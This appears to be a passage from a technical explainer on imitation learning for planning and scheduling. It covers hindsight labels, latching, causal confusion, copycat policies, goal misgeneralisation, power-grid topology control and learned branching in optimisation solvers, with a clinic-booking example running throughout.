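The prizes are another likely reason. If the hindsight plans send a certain kind of order immediately half the time, the network can give it a middling prize, and the routing program will include it only if a van is already passing nearby. The system can therefore reach a sensible choice by averaging prizes instead of decisions, which can't be averaged when the options are Dr Patel and Dr Lopez.

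Training on better hindsight plans did not improve the policy. When the solver searched for 15 minutes for each training plan, the resulting policy came within 4.79% of the benchmark. The gap was 5.15% with an hour of search and 6.18% with the best of ten one-hour searches. Results for the other time limits showed no clear trend. Baty and colleagues concluded that the hindsight plan may not be the best thing to imitate.

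Before training anything, an analyst can check for this problem by sampling a few dozen futures from one recorded state and solving each of them. If the first decision is nearly always the same, hindsight labels should be fairly safe. If it keeps changing, the analyst should calculate the average cost of every option across those futures, including options that were never the best in any of them.

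### Ordering stock at JD.com

The largest practical test comes from JD.com, a Chinese online retailer. In *A Practical End-to-End Inventory Management Model with Deep Learning*, Qi, Shi and colleagues trained a neural network to decide how much of each product a warehouse should order. They labelled each past order with the quantity that would have been best, given the demand and delivery times that followed.

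A short formula gives the label. Suppose storing an item costs 1 per day, being short of one costs 9 per day, and the next delivery comes 20 days after this one. Covering the last day's demand would mean storing each of those items for 19 days, at a cost of 19, to avoid a one-day shortage that costs 9. The best order therefore covers demand for the first 19 days, minus any stock left when the order arrives. According to Qi and colleagues, labelling with a solver that accounts for uncertainty would be computationally intractable at this scale.

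In a test on records for 24,333 food products, the network's total cost was 23.1% above the hindsight optimum. Two methods that used the same type of network for forecasting, but chose the order quantity in a separate step, were 35.9% and 37.5% above it. The network held more stock than the hindsight plan and had lower shortage costs, so it had learned to keep some buffer stock that the individual labels don't include.

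The field experiment ran for 30 days from the end of March 2020. The new method controlled 6,097 product-warehouse combinations, and the researchers compared them with an equal number under JD.com's existing system.

| Measure | New method | Existing system | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage cost | 598 | 810 | −26.1% |
| Shortage cost | 496 | 1,028 | −51.7% |
| Total cost | 1,095 | 1,837 | −40.4% |

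The products weren't assigned at random. JD.com's sales teams volunteered them, and the researchers matched them with products that had similar demand and delivery times. They also compared each group's costs with its costs in the previous month. By that measure, the new method saved 637 points, or about 37% of what the volunteered products would have cost if they had followed the comparison products' trend. Both estimates are large, but teams may have volunteered products for reasons that matching on two variables doesn't capture. The experiment also compares the method with JD.com's existing system, so it can't show whether hindsight was the best expert to copy.

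Hindsight labels suit stock orders for some of the same reasons they suit deliveries. If the best order would be 80 crates in one future and 120 in another, an order of 100 is usually a reasonable compromise, and the next order can correct part of the error.

Shen, Sun and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at JD.com, report in *JD.com Improves Fulfillment Efficiency with Data-driven Integrated Assortment Planning and Inventory Allocation* that the method performs poorly when demand fluctuates. We would expect this from the argument about averaging, since the best order then varies more between futures, but they don't give it as the reason. They also needed to divide stock between a regional warehouse and several local ones. Even with known demand, there were too many combinations of stock levels to compute the labels, so they trained the network directly on costs in a simulation instead.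 Another recent JD.com method, *ORPR* (2025), still uses solver-derived labels for the initial training, then improves the policy by reinforcement learning. On historical data for 5,319 snack products, it reduced the average time in stock by 1.73 days compared with the company's existing system and kept products available slightly more often.

### Knowledge that never reaches the log

Human experts rarely know the future, but they can still have information that the learner lacks. A receptionist can hear how ill a caller sounds. If the data omits this, a model trained to imitate her will learn a blend of her decisions for mild and severe cases, just as it would when imitating an expert with hindsight. Unlike hindsight, this information is available when she decides, so the clinic can start recording it. Asking experts why they treated two seemingly identical cases differently is a simple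 way to find missing fields.

When some of the receptionist's knowledge is too awkward to record, the clinic could ask her to label cases using only what appears on the booking screen. She might then choose a cautious option that she would never need with the caller on the line, such as passing the call to a nurse. Her decisions would be worse than her usual ones, but the learner could copy them.

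How much hidden information a clone can recover by itself depends on how long that information affects the expert's decisions. A caller's breathlessness affects one decision and leaves no trace in later ones. But if Dr Patel is leaving early today, that affects every booking until the evening, and a learner could work it out from what happens during the day. Giving the learner the session's history as well as the current state is the obvious remedy, but it can make plain cloning perform worse.

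### Latching

Suppose that the receptionist knows each morning whether Dr Patel is leaving early, and books afternoon patients with Dr Patel only if the doctor is staying. In her log, one such booking is good evidence that more will follow, and a clone that takes the session's history as input learns this. When the clone takes over, it has no information about the doctor's plans and happens to make an afternoon booking with Dr Patel. It then treats its own booking as evidence that the doctor is staying, and keeps making more.

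Researchers call this repetition of past actions *latching*. In the 2022 paper *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues list reports of it from self-driving research, where cars repeated their previous steering, braking or acceleration. Ortega and colleagues described the same behaviour in 2021 as "self-delusion", and their test problem shows how it works.

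In one version, one of five buttons is correct for the whole session. The expert knows which one, presses it 80% of the time, and otherwise presses one of the others at random. After each press a light shows "right" or "wrong", but it is inaccurate 30% of the time. The learner sees only the presses and the lights.

With nothing to go on, the learner starts by pressing a random button, say button 1. If the *expert* had pressed it, that would be strong evidence, because the expert presses button 1 with probability 0.8 when it is correct and 0.05 when, for example, button 3 is. The ratio is 16 to 1. A clone applies this ratio to its own press. If the light then shows "wrong", the odds of button 1 against any other single button become

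$$\frac{0.8}{0.05}\times\frac{0.3}{0.7}\approx 6.9.$$

The probability the clone gives button 1 therefore rises from 20% to 63%, although the only real evidence, the light, counts against that button. A learner that ignored its own press and used only the light would lower the probability to about 10%. When Swamy and colleagues simulated this case, the clone picked a button at random and kept pressing it. After 2,000 presses, it still did no better than chance, which is one in five.

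Whether a clone latches can depend on small details. In this example, a "wrong" light outweighs the clone's own press only if the light errs less than about 6% of the time. Swamy and colleagues found similarly abrupt switches between success and failure when they varied the reliability of the light and of the expert. A less reliable expert made latching rarer, because the expert's presses were weaker evidence of which button was correct.

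Letting the learner act during training removes the false evidence. With DAgger, even after the learner has pressed button 1 ten times, the expert still answers "button 3". The data then include histories in which past presses don't predict the right answer, so the learner has to rely on the lights. Swamy and colleagues prove that methods of this kind, using either an expert who answers questions or practice in a simulator, eventually match the expert's average performance if the history sooner or later reveals the hidden fact and the learner can recover from early mistakes. On simulated control tasks, these methods did better when they could see the history, while cloning did worse.

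Latching may also have contributed to the clinic results. The learner's inputs don't include a list of past decisions, but the diary records them. A hindsight expert fills the diary with routine patients when it knows that few urgent ones will call, so in its log a full diary at noon predicts a quiet afternoon. A clone that has filled the diary by mistake may therefore accept even more routine patients. DAgger would break this link by adding full diaries from busy days. The other experts can't see the future, so their bookings don't carry this signal, and DAgger would have less to correct. But even a learner that interpreted the history perfectly would do worse than the hindsight expert, because it finds out who the later callers are only after making the bookings that depended on them.

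## Why might a copied planner follow the wrong cue?

Latching happens when the expert knew something that the learner can't see. But a clone can also go wrong when its inputs contain everything the expert used, because more than one rule may fit the demonstrations and training tends to find whichever is easiest to learn. For example, the clone in the first section learned to refuse a caller because it had refused the last one.

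### An effect mistaken for a cause

Suppose a clone learns to drive from camera images that include a dashboard light, which comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking almost perfectly, so the clone learns to brake when the light is on. But when the clone is driving, the light stays off until the car brakes, so a clone that relies on the light never starts braking. A clone trained with the dashboard covered has to rely on the road instead, so it drives better despite having less information. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives this example and uses the term *causal confusion* for relying on a misleading cue of this kind.

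They tested the idea on five simulated control tasks and video games. For each one, they trained two clones on the same demonstrations, but gave one clone the expert's previous action as an extra input. In the video games, this action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Both clones predicted held-out expert decisions almost perfectly. In use, the clone with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to do equally well or failed completely. In Pong, that clone even had the lower error on held-out recordings.

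The researchers planted that cue on purpose, but similar cues also occur naturally. De Haan and colleagues cite results from Wang and colleagues, who trained two policies to drive in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. The policies differed only in whether they saw the car's recent path.

| Input | Error on held-out recordings | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| With recent path | 0.834 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
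| Without it | 0.989 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The policy that predicted the expert better had almost twice as many collisions (6.49 ± 5.72 against 3.38 ± 2.55). The counts varied widely, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

### Finding out what the expert responded to

An analyst often can't tell causes from false cues using statistics from the log. In one of the five tasks, a car has to climb a hill, and the previous step fully determines its position and speed. Once the analyst knows the previous state and action, each input adds at most 0.03 bits of information about the expert's next action. The false cue adds slightly more than the two real causes.

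De Haan and colleagues therefore ran experiments. The expert might have used any of $2^n$ subsets of $n$ inputs, or 16,384 subsets for a task with 14 inputs. They trained a single network to work with any subset by hiding a random set of inputs at each training step and indicating which ones remained. They then searched for the right subset in one of two ways.

- *Expert queries.* Collect states by running the network, pick those where the different subsets lead to the most disagreement, and ask the expert about them. Keep the subset that agrees best with the answers.
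- *Trial runs.* Run the policy for one subset, record its total reward, and repeat with others. A linear model estimates how much each input helps, so there is no need to try every subset.

On the two simplest tasks, trial runs found the correct inputs after tens of runs. On one of these, a simulated hopping robot, GAIL needed about 1,500 runs to do as well, although the false cue didn't harm its performance. Expert queries also helped on both tasks. DAgger needed hundreds of labels on the hill task and tens of thousands on the hopping robot to reach similar rewards. Queries didn't work in the video games, and the researchers think this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for reward.

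The method also needs inputs that separate causes from cues. When the researchers scrambled the hill task's inputs so that each mixed several quantities, the reward after 20 expert queries fell from −140 to −165. A booking log with named fields should therefore suit the method better than camera images. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that needs neither expert queries nor rewards. It varies the system's starting state to find inputs that can safely be hidden. Under certain assumptions, it provably never hides an input that the expert used, but the paper tests it on only two simple control problems.

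### Repeating the last decision

A power station might start a generator every morning and stop it every night. A clone that repeats the previous hour's decision is right in 22 of 24 hours, but if the generator is off when the clone takes over, the clone never starts it. This is the *copycat problem*. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) notes that researchers have also called it "inertia" and "causal confusion".

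Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, suggest that a clone learns to copy the previous decision when the expert's decisions change slowly and the inputs reveal the last one. To check for this, they trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it. In all six of their simulated robot tasks, the clone's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. For the hopping robot, the prediction error for the clone was about one-eighth of that for the expert. An analyst can run the same check on a scheduling clone using only a simulator and the log.

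Hiding the past from the clone isn't a good solution because it can remove useful information. In five of the six tasks, clones that saw two moments did better than clones that saw one, because a single moment doesn't show how fast anything is moving. Start-up costs make a generator's previous status relevant to the next decision. Instead of hiding the past, Wen and colleagues trained a second network to guess the previous action from the clone's internal features, while training the clone to make this guess difficult. The second network also saw the current action, so the clone had no reason to discard information that the two actions share. The researchers also penalised the clone for keeping more information than it needed.

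In a walking task, this raised the clone's reward from 592 to 1,296, compared with 2,428 for the expert. DAgger reached 2,170 but needed 1,000 expert labels. On the hopping robot, a version without the information penalty had more than ten times the original clone's error on recorded data but received more than twice its reward.

Newer policies can have the opposite problem, relying too little on past actions. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, studied diffusion policies, which produce actions by gradually removing noise from a random guess. The link between one action and the next was 10 to 100 times weaker in these policies than in the demonstrations, whereas older policies trained with squared error still showed the copycat pattern. They therefore trained diffusion policies to predict their past actions as well as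 their future ones. Across six simulated tasks, this improved performance by over 60% on average compared with the same policies without the extra training. So an analyst should check whether a policy relies too much or too little on past actions before choosing a remedy.

Predicting further ahead also seems to help, since the last action is a worse guide to actions further in the future. *BPP* (2026) found that policies with access to their history did significantly better when they learned to predict 50 actions at a time instead of 10, even when they carried out only 10 before observing again. This may be another reason action chunking works.

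### Missing the one decision that matters

A clone can also fail because its training data make most decisions too easy. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) showed this with a *path-star graph*, in which several separate paths, or arms, lead away from a central starting point. The model receives a shuffled list of links and a destination at the end of one arm, and has to write out the path from the center to that destination.

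*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) includes a small graph in which the start is node 4 and the destination is node 7.

- 4 → 8 → 2 → 7
- 4 → 9 → 1 → 3
- 4 → 5 → 10 → 6

Training turns the correct path into three examples, each of which shows the model the correct path so far. This is called *teacher forcing*.

| Path so far | Next node | How to find it |
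|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | Trace the path back from 7 to 2 to 8 |
| 4, 8 | 2 | Look up the link that starts at 8 |
| 4, 8, 2 | 7 | Look up the link that starts at 2 |

A model that learns only to look up links has to guess the first decision but gets the last two right every time. It scores $(\tfrac13+1+1)/3\approx78\%$ on individual decisions but reaches the destination only a third of the time. With arms of 19 links, it would score 96% on individual decisions and still reach the destination only a third of the time.

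Bachmann and Nagarajan trained two transformers and Mamba, a different kind of network, on 200,000 graphs. The models fitted the training data perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they found the right path about as often as random guessing would. To confirm the reason, the researchers gave the models a random first node. In nearly every case, the models followed the path from that node to its end, even when it led to the wrong place.

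In the graph task, the model gets the crucial first step wrong even on problems just like those it trained on, whereas in compounding error each step by itself is nearly always right. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that once the model can look up links, it learns nothing more about planning from the later nodes. The first node alone is a weak training signal, because tracing the path back doesn't improve the model's prediction until every step of the trace is correct.

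Even the small models solved the task when trained to write the path backwards. Hiding the earlier nodes during training also worked on some of the easier graphs, but in most cases the models couldn't fit the training data.

Frydenlund reproduced the failure and found that training on the first node alone fails too. The harm therefore comes from losing the help of the later nodes, not from direct interference by the lookup rule. Input order also matters. When the links of each arm stayed together in order and the destination came before the graph, the models solved the task in every trial. When the links were shuffled, they failed every time, wherever the destination appeared.

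*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measures how far ahead models can learn to look when they must give only the first node. A small transformer could learn this when the arms had three nodes after the start, but not when they had four, as in Frydenlund's graphs. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five after further training, and GPT-5.4 reached seven from examples in its prompt, with its written reasoning switched off. These limits are generous, because any accuracy reliably above chance counted as success. In the same study, models trained to write out the trace from the destination solved graphs with twenty steps after only 20 training updates.

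Changing the training target can also help. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the next two nodes at once, although the models still produced one node at a time when generating a path. On graphs with two arms, accuracy rose from 50% to 100%. Inside the models, attention went first to the destination and then back along the path. The researchers also tested a tree with a choice at every node, where the lookup rule doesn't work. Predicting several nodes still did better in most settings, so it does more than remove the shortcut. It may hurt performance on other tasks, since *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that several such methods made ordinary next-word prediction significantly worse.

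A model that learns delivery routes one stop at a time sees the driver's correct earlier stops during training. Relying on those earlier stops could explain why the pointer network trained on Amazon routes so often picked the wrong first zone, but the data may also lack the drivers' reasons for starting where they did. Scoring the first decision separately would be easy and would at least reveal the weakness.

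### Good at the wrong thing

Some policies stay competent under distribution shift but pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gave the first demonstrations. In one example, an agent learns to reach a coin that is always in the same place. When the coin is moved, the agent still avoids obstacles skilfully but goes to the coin's old position.

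In an experiment from *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every time. During training, an expert visited them in the right order, so following the expert worked well. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always used a wrong order, and the agent followed the anti-expert. The agent had been trained by reinforcement learning with correct feedback, but it had learned to imitate.

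Agents trained by cloning can make similar mistakes. *STEVE-1* (2023) describes an agent for the game Minecraft that takes instructions from short videos. After a video of someone punching a cow, the agent may run to the nearest animal and punch that. The developers saw fewer such mistakes with more training data but had not measured the trend closely.

At the clinic, urgent patients tend to call late, so a clone could learn to save openings for late callers instead of urgent ones. Both goals fit the log, like the rewards that agree until the road changes. If urgent patients start calling in the morning, the clone will turn some of them away to keep room for routine patients in the afternoon. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that making a planner more competent can make matters worse when it has learned the wrong goal. For example, a better forecast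 of afternoon calls would help the clone save openings for routine patients instead of urgent ones.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) distinguishes the two kinds of failure by measuring how well a policy does where the right and wrong goals agree, and how well it achieves the wrong goal where they differ. The clinic's clone has the wrong goal if it does well on both measures, and has lost competence if it does badly on both. Someone has to guess the wrong goal before running this test, and even the researchers found it hard to define one for one of their test problems.

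### Testing for wrong cues before deployment

The simplest test is to change one input and leave the rest alone. An analyst can take recorded states from the clinic, flip the field showing whether the last caller got an appointment, and see whether the clone's decision changes. If it does, the analyst can ask the receptionist about a few of those cases. The test needs no simulator, but it finds only cues that the analyst thinks to check.

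Another approach is to keep the history and change the goal. Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, took one-second driving histories from Waymo's public data and generated several destinations for each, reached by turning, changing lanes or going straight. They ran planners on these in a closed-loop simulator. A planner that only continues its past motion can do well on the original destination but will miss the others. They report that adding reinforcement learning made a planner safer and more adaptable than imitation alone. A delivery firm could similarly keep the morning's stops and change the afternoon's orders.

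Another useful test is to vary how much history the planner receives. *WorldToken* (2026) trained robot policies with histories of length 1, 2, 5 and 10. Error on recorded data kept falling as the history grew, but success in use was highest at length 5. Shortening the history given to an already trained policy shows that it relies on the past, but this test is less informative because policies trained with short histories from the start recovered much of the lost success. Retraining the planner at each history length and running every version in closed loop is therefore a fairer comparison.

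## What happens when the network, demand or problem size changes?

A clone that relies on the right inputs can still fail when the problem changes. If its performance drops, the new conditions may be harder for any policy, or they may differ too much from the training data. An analyst can distinguish these causes by running the expert under the same new conditions, as researchers have done for power grids.

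### Power lines that fail without warning

Grid operators can't send electricity down a chosen line, because physics determines how it spreads through the network. When a line is overloaded, they can pay power stations to change their output. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) describes rearranging the connections inside a substation as an alternative that costs almost nothing. In the grids described here, each substation has two *busbars*, metal bars to which lines, generators and customers connect. Power flows only between items on the same busbar, so moving one end of a line to the other busbar changes the flows elsewhere. If nobody relieves an overloaded line, it eventually disconnects, its power moves to other lines, and those may fail too.

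In *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions*, De Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2024) cloned two rule-based experts on a simulated grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. A policy can rearrange one substation every five minutes, and it completes a day if the grid keeps supplying its customers until midnight. Both experts wait until a line reaches 97% of its limit. The greedy expert then simulates every possible rearrangement and picks the one with the lowest peak loading. The outage-aware expert also simulates each option with various lines switched off, and picks the one with the mildest worst case.

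The clone was a plain neural network trained on about 196,000 decisions. Those for the intact grid came from the outage-aware expert, and those for grids with one of six lines out all day came from the greedy expert. In the hardest test, the same six lines failed at random, one at a time, for four hours twice a day. The clone had therefore trained on every layout in the test, but never on a line failing or returning partway through a day.

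| Policy | Days completed, intact grid | Days completed, unplanned outages | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 59.8% | 46.6% | none |
| Greedy expert | 99.7% | 81.8% | 677 ms |
| Outage-aware expert | 100% | 92.4% | 4,700 ms |
| Clone | 96.3% | 86.3% | 0.6 ms |
| Clone with simulator check | 99.0% | 89.6% | 11 ms |
| Same, with greedy expert for overloads | 99.9% | 93.8% | 33 ms |
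| Same, with outage-aware expert for overloads | 100.0% | 95.2% | 93 ms |

The clone did better than the greedy expert under unplanned outages, probably because it learned its decisions for the intact grid from the outage-aware expert. The greedy expert relieves the line that is currently most heavily loaded, without considering what would happen if another line failed. With the clone, the grid is more likely to be in a safe layout when a line fails.

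A fairer comparison is with the outage-aware expert, which hands control to the greedy expert during an outage, because the clone learned from that same combination. The clone completed 10 percentage points fewer days under unplanned outages than on the intact grid, but this expert, which does not rely on imitation, also lost 7.6 points. Most of the clone's drop therefore reflects a harder task. The gap between the clone and the expert grew by only 2.4 points, from 3.7 to 6.1.

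Even those 2.4 points may not come from distribution shift. When one particular line was out all day, a situation the training data covered, the clone completed 88.2% of days and the greedy expert 94.8%. This 6.6-point gap is slightly larger than the gap under unplanned outages. Copying errors seem to do more harm whenever the grid is under strain, whether or not the conditions are new. De Jong and colleagues suspect that distribution shift contributed and recommend trying DAgger, which would help show whether it did.

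### What a simulator check adds

With the simulator check, the program simulates the clone's choice before carrying it out, and does nothing instead if the choice would raise the peak loading and push a line over its limit. This cut the failure rate by 2.7 percentage points on the intact grid and 3.3 under unplanned outages. In another version, an expert takes over once a line is overloaded. With the greedy expert as the backup, the share of days completed under outages was 12 percentage points higher than with the greedy expert alone, and the system took about a twentieth of the time.

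Surprisingly, these combinations beat both experts under outages. De Jong and colleagues point out that the clone chooses rare actions even less often than the experts do. Common actions may be common because they work in many situations, so this bias could lead to sturdier layouts. Another possible explanation is that the training data left out days when the expert failed. Similar filtering helped the missile-defence policy. No one has yet tested either explanation directly.

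The check adapts to a change only if the simulator does. Grid operators know which lines are out and can update their simulator at once, but a clinic that doesn't know its callers have changed would check its bookings against the old demand.

### Layouts missing from the data

A plain neural network has a fixed input for each measurement. If a line that was always in service during training goes out, its inputs drop to zero, which the neural network was never trained to handle. A *graph neural network* represents each generator, customer and line end as a node. It applies the same learned function to every node and passes information along the connections between them. When a line goes out, information stops passing along it, but the function at each node stays the same.

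De Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2025), in *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control*, compared a plain neural network with two kinds of graph network to test whether a graph helps when two lines that never failed in training go out. In the simple graph, a node receives information only from items on its own busbar and from the other end of its line. It receives nothing from items on the other busbar, even though the decision is whether to move the node there. The richer graph adds a separate type of connection to those items.

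| Model | Agreement with expert, familiar layouts | Agreement with expert, new layouts | Days completed, new outages | Same, with simulator check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 76.6% | 34.7% | 83.7% | 87.9% |
| Simple graph | 73.0% | 61.1% | 86.1% | 89.3% |
| Richer graph | 78.5% | 65.1% | 88.0% | 91.5% |
| Richer graph trained on the new layouts | not tested | 80.7% | 92.7% | 95.0% |

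Under the new outages, the plain network agreed with the expert less than half as often as under the familiar ones, but it still completed 83.7% of days, compared with 86.3% before. One reason is that the grid was intact for two-thirds of each day. Several actions may also solve the same problem, so disagreeing with the expert isn't always harmful. The new outages were also easier to handle, since the greedy expert completed 86.3% of days under them, compared with 81.8% under the familiar ones.

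The last row of the table is therefore a better measure. Switching from the plain network to the richer graph gained 4.3 percentage points, and training on the new layouts gained another 4.7. That training used about 42,000 examples, roughly a fifth as many as the original training set. Together, the two changes recovered all of the lost performance, with each contributing about half.

Two lines on one small grid are little evidence, and the ranking of the graphs may depend on how the policy learns. Degenkolb, Huang and Schäfer (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Graph Representations for GNN-Based Power Grid Control*, trained policies by reinforcement learning on a similar grid. Policies using a compact graph with one node per busbar in use did best, completing 96.7% of test episodes. Those using the richer graph completed 93.3%, hardly more than the 92.9% for a plain neural network, whose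 results varied much more between training runs. The study didn't test changed layouts, so it doesn't contradict the advantage that graphs had on them.

Claims of transfer to entirely different grids need a close look. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026), a controller trained by reinforcement learning on a 14-substation grid ran a much larger one without retraining. All four versions lasted exactly 200 steps on average, including one without the hierarchy or the safety filter. The runs presumably stopped at 200 steps. If so, survival can't show which version transfers better or whether the task was difficult. A do-nothing policy would be a useful comparison, since it completed 54% of days in the test with two new line failures.

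### Better labels and simpler policies

The greedy expert simulates every action but an ordinary clone learns only which one came first. Hassouna, Holzhüter and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control*, kept the other results as *soft labels*. If action $a$ would leave the most heavily loaded line at a fraction $\rho_a$ of its limit, its label is

$$\Psi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{(1-\rho_a)/0.01}}{\sum_{a'}e^{(1-\rho_{a'})/0.01}}.$$

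Suppose three actions would leave the peak loading at 85%, 86% and 95%. Their soft labels are about 0.73, 0.27 and almost zero, whereas ordinary labels would be 1, 0 and 0. The soft labels show that the second action is nearly as good as the first.

The test grid had 118 substations and 2,030 possible actions. Doing nothing scores 0 and completing every week scores 80. The greedy expert scored 37.9, while graph networks scored 38.3 with ordinary labels and 43.8 with soft labels. Both networks simulated their preferred actions before choosing, so the difference comes from the labels. The paper's headline gain of 17% over the expert comes from a version that also simulates line failures at decision time. Without the line-failure simulations, the gain is about 16%.

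Hassouna and colleagues argue that soft labels make a policy more robust in unseen states, because the policy learns which actions work in many situations. This is plausible and fits the chess results, where networks that learned Stockfish's values beat those that learned only its moves. However, Hassouna and colleagues trained and tested on the same grid, so it isn't yet clear whether soft labels help when the grid changes.

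Good results on the training grid can obscure a reason to expect poor results on other grids. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, trained a neural network by reinforcement learning on a 14-substation grid, then trained a decision tree with 100 leaves to imitate it. The tree kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 test episodes, compared with 37 for the network. They suggest the tree did better because it always made the same choice in the same state, while the network sometimes picked poor actions at random.

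The teacher relied mainly on line loading, whereas the tree relied mainly on which busbar each item was connected to. About 90% of the training examples reached a single point in the tree, which always recommends the same rearrangement of one substation. Dmitruka and Freivalds warn that such rules may fail if the same layout occurs under different electrical conditions. The rule also would not apply to a grid with different substations.

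### Larger problems

Organisations often want to train a policy on small problems and use it on large ones, because slow experts may take too long to label the large ones. Some policies can be used this way because they score each option separately. For example, the pairwise scheduling method learned from games with 10 missiles and still sped up the solver on games with 20.

The best-known measurements concern branching, the choice a solver makes when it splits a problem into smaller cases. The *strong branching* rule solves two simpler problems for every candidate variable before choosing one. It usually produces the smallest search trees but is far too slow to use throughout. In *Exact Combinatorial Optimization with Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gasse, Chételat and colleagues (2019) trained a graph network to copy 100,000 of its decisions on small problems. The network applies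 the same functions to every variable and constraint, so it accepts problems of any size.

The table compares the clone's solving time with that of SCIP, an established solver, when SCIP uses its default branching rule. Set covering means choosing the cheapest group of options that meets every requirement, such as shifts that cover every hour. The independent set problem is to find the largest group of points in a network with no direct links between them.

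| Problem | Training size | Twice the size | Three to four times the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set covering | 27% faster | 29% faster | 11% faster |
| Auctions with bids on bundles | 32% faster | 41% faster | 16% faster |
| Choosing facility locations | 17% faster | 23% faster | 11% faster |
| Independent set | 27% faster | 74% slower | 1% faster |

The clone stayed ahead on three kinds of problem, though its lead was smaller at the largest size. It was unreliable on independent sets. The 1% in the last row makes the clone look better than it was, because it solved only 29 of the 100 largest problems within an hour, compared with 42 for the default rule, and each unsolved problem counted as just one hour. In early experiments with even larger problems, the clone trained on small problems did worse, but one trained on medium-sized problems did well.

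A design choice that makes no difference at the training size can matter at a larger one. Gasse and colleagues compared summing the information that reaches a node with averaging it. On small set-covering problems, both versions agreed with the expert equally often and took almost the same time. On the largest ones, averaging was about 7% slower. Averaging discards the number of constraints a variable appears in, which may matter more in bigger problems.

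Larger problems also give the policy more wrong options to choose from. Suppose that each wrong option has a 1% chance, independently, of scoring higher than the right one. The policy then makes a mistake 17% of the time with 20 options and 63% of the time with 100, even though its scores are just as accurate. A larger problem usually requires more decisions too, so copying errors can build up over more steps.

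In branching, a few mistakes can make the search much longer. Cheng and Basu (2026) proved in *Theoretical Challenges in Learning for Branch-and-Cut* that $k$ departures from strong branching can make the search tree exponentially larger in $k$. In another of their constructions, a clone matches the expert's scores arbitrarily closely, yet the expert needs at most $2n+1$ cases and the clone at least $2^{n+1}-1$. For $n=20$, that is 41 versus about two million. The quadratic bound on compounding errors doesn't rule this out, because it assumes a plan of fixed length, whereas a bad branching decision makes the search itself longer. These are worst-case results, and the solver still finds the right answer if it has enough time.

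### What later branching studies changed

Later imitated policies are faster, but problem size still affects their performance. The method in *Dynamic Stratified Contrastive Learning with Upstream Augmentation for MILP Branching* (2025) improved solving time by 26% on average over the network of Gasse and colleagues. Its improvement over the next-best method was 21% on easy problems and 11% on hard ones. *Collab-Solver* (2025) trains branching together with the choice of extra constraints that tighten the problem. On three artificial problem types with changed sizes, it cut SCIP's solving time by nearly half.

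A change in the kind of problem is a harder test than a change in size. Ben Mhamed, Kamal-Idrissi and El Fallah Seghrouchni (2025) argue in *Learning Branching Policies for MILPs with Proximal Policy Optimization* that imitated policies overfit to the expert's demonstrations and struggle with problems that have a different structure. Their own policy, trained by reinforcement learning, often did better than earlier learned policies, particularly on unfamiliar problems.

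A policy learned by imitation can work on more types of problem if its demonstrations are more varied. *Speeding Up Mixed-Integer Programming Solvers with Sparse Learning for Branching* (2026) describes a 2021 study that trained on several problem families at once and gave the model information about the search so far. The resulting policies worked across varied types of problem. Simpler policies may also generalize better. In *LLM4Branch* (2026), a language model wrote short branching programs, and the researchers selected them by search tree size instead of agreement with an expert. The programs often beat the solver's default rule on unseen problem families, although the researchers used only a handful of problems to select them.

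Routing research has progressed similarly. In *Learning the Travelling Salesperson Problem Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2020), Joshi, Cappart and colleagues reported that networks that nearly matched standard solvers on small maps failed to generalize to maps of practical size. In *Neural Combinatorial Optimization with Heavy Decoder* (2023), Luo, Lin and colleagues trained a network on solved routes with 100 stops and obtained nearly optimal routes with up to 1,000. After each choice, their network recalculates how the remaining stops relate to each other, so the remaining problem gradually comes to resemble those in training.

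### New demand and new objectives

A clone's inputs may not show a change in demand. Suppose that one opening is left at two o'clock and a routine patient calls. In the log, the chance of a later urgent call at that hour was 20%, so the receptionist accepted. Then a nearby practice closes and the chance rises to 60%. Accepting now loses 120 points on average, and refusing loses 50. A clone whose only inputs are the time and the diary will keep accepting, which loses an average of 70 points more than refusing each time.

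If the clone had received a forecast of urgent calls as an input, it could have learned the receptionist's actual rule, which is to refuse when the chance of an urgent call is above one quarter. That rule still works after the practice closes, as long as someone updates the forecast and the log includes days with both high and low forecasts.

In the grid study, both experts simulated the next step using forecasts of generation and demand, but the clone didn't receive those forecasts. De Jong and colleagues suspect this is why nearly identical grid states had different expert actions. The clone was right 93% of the time when a state's nearest neighbour in the data had the same expert action, compared with 44% when the neighbour had a different one.

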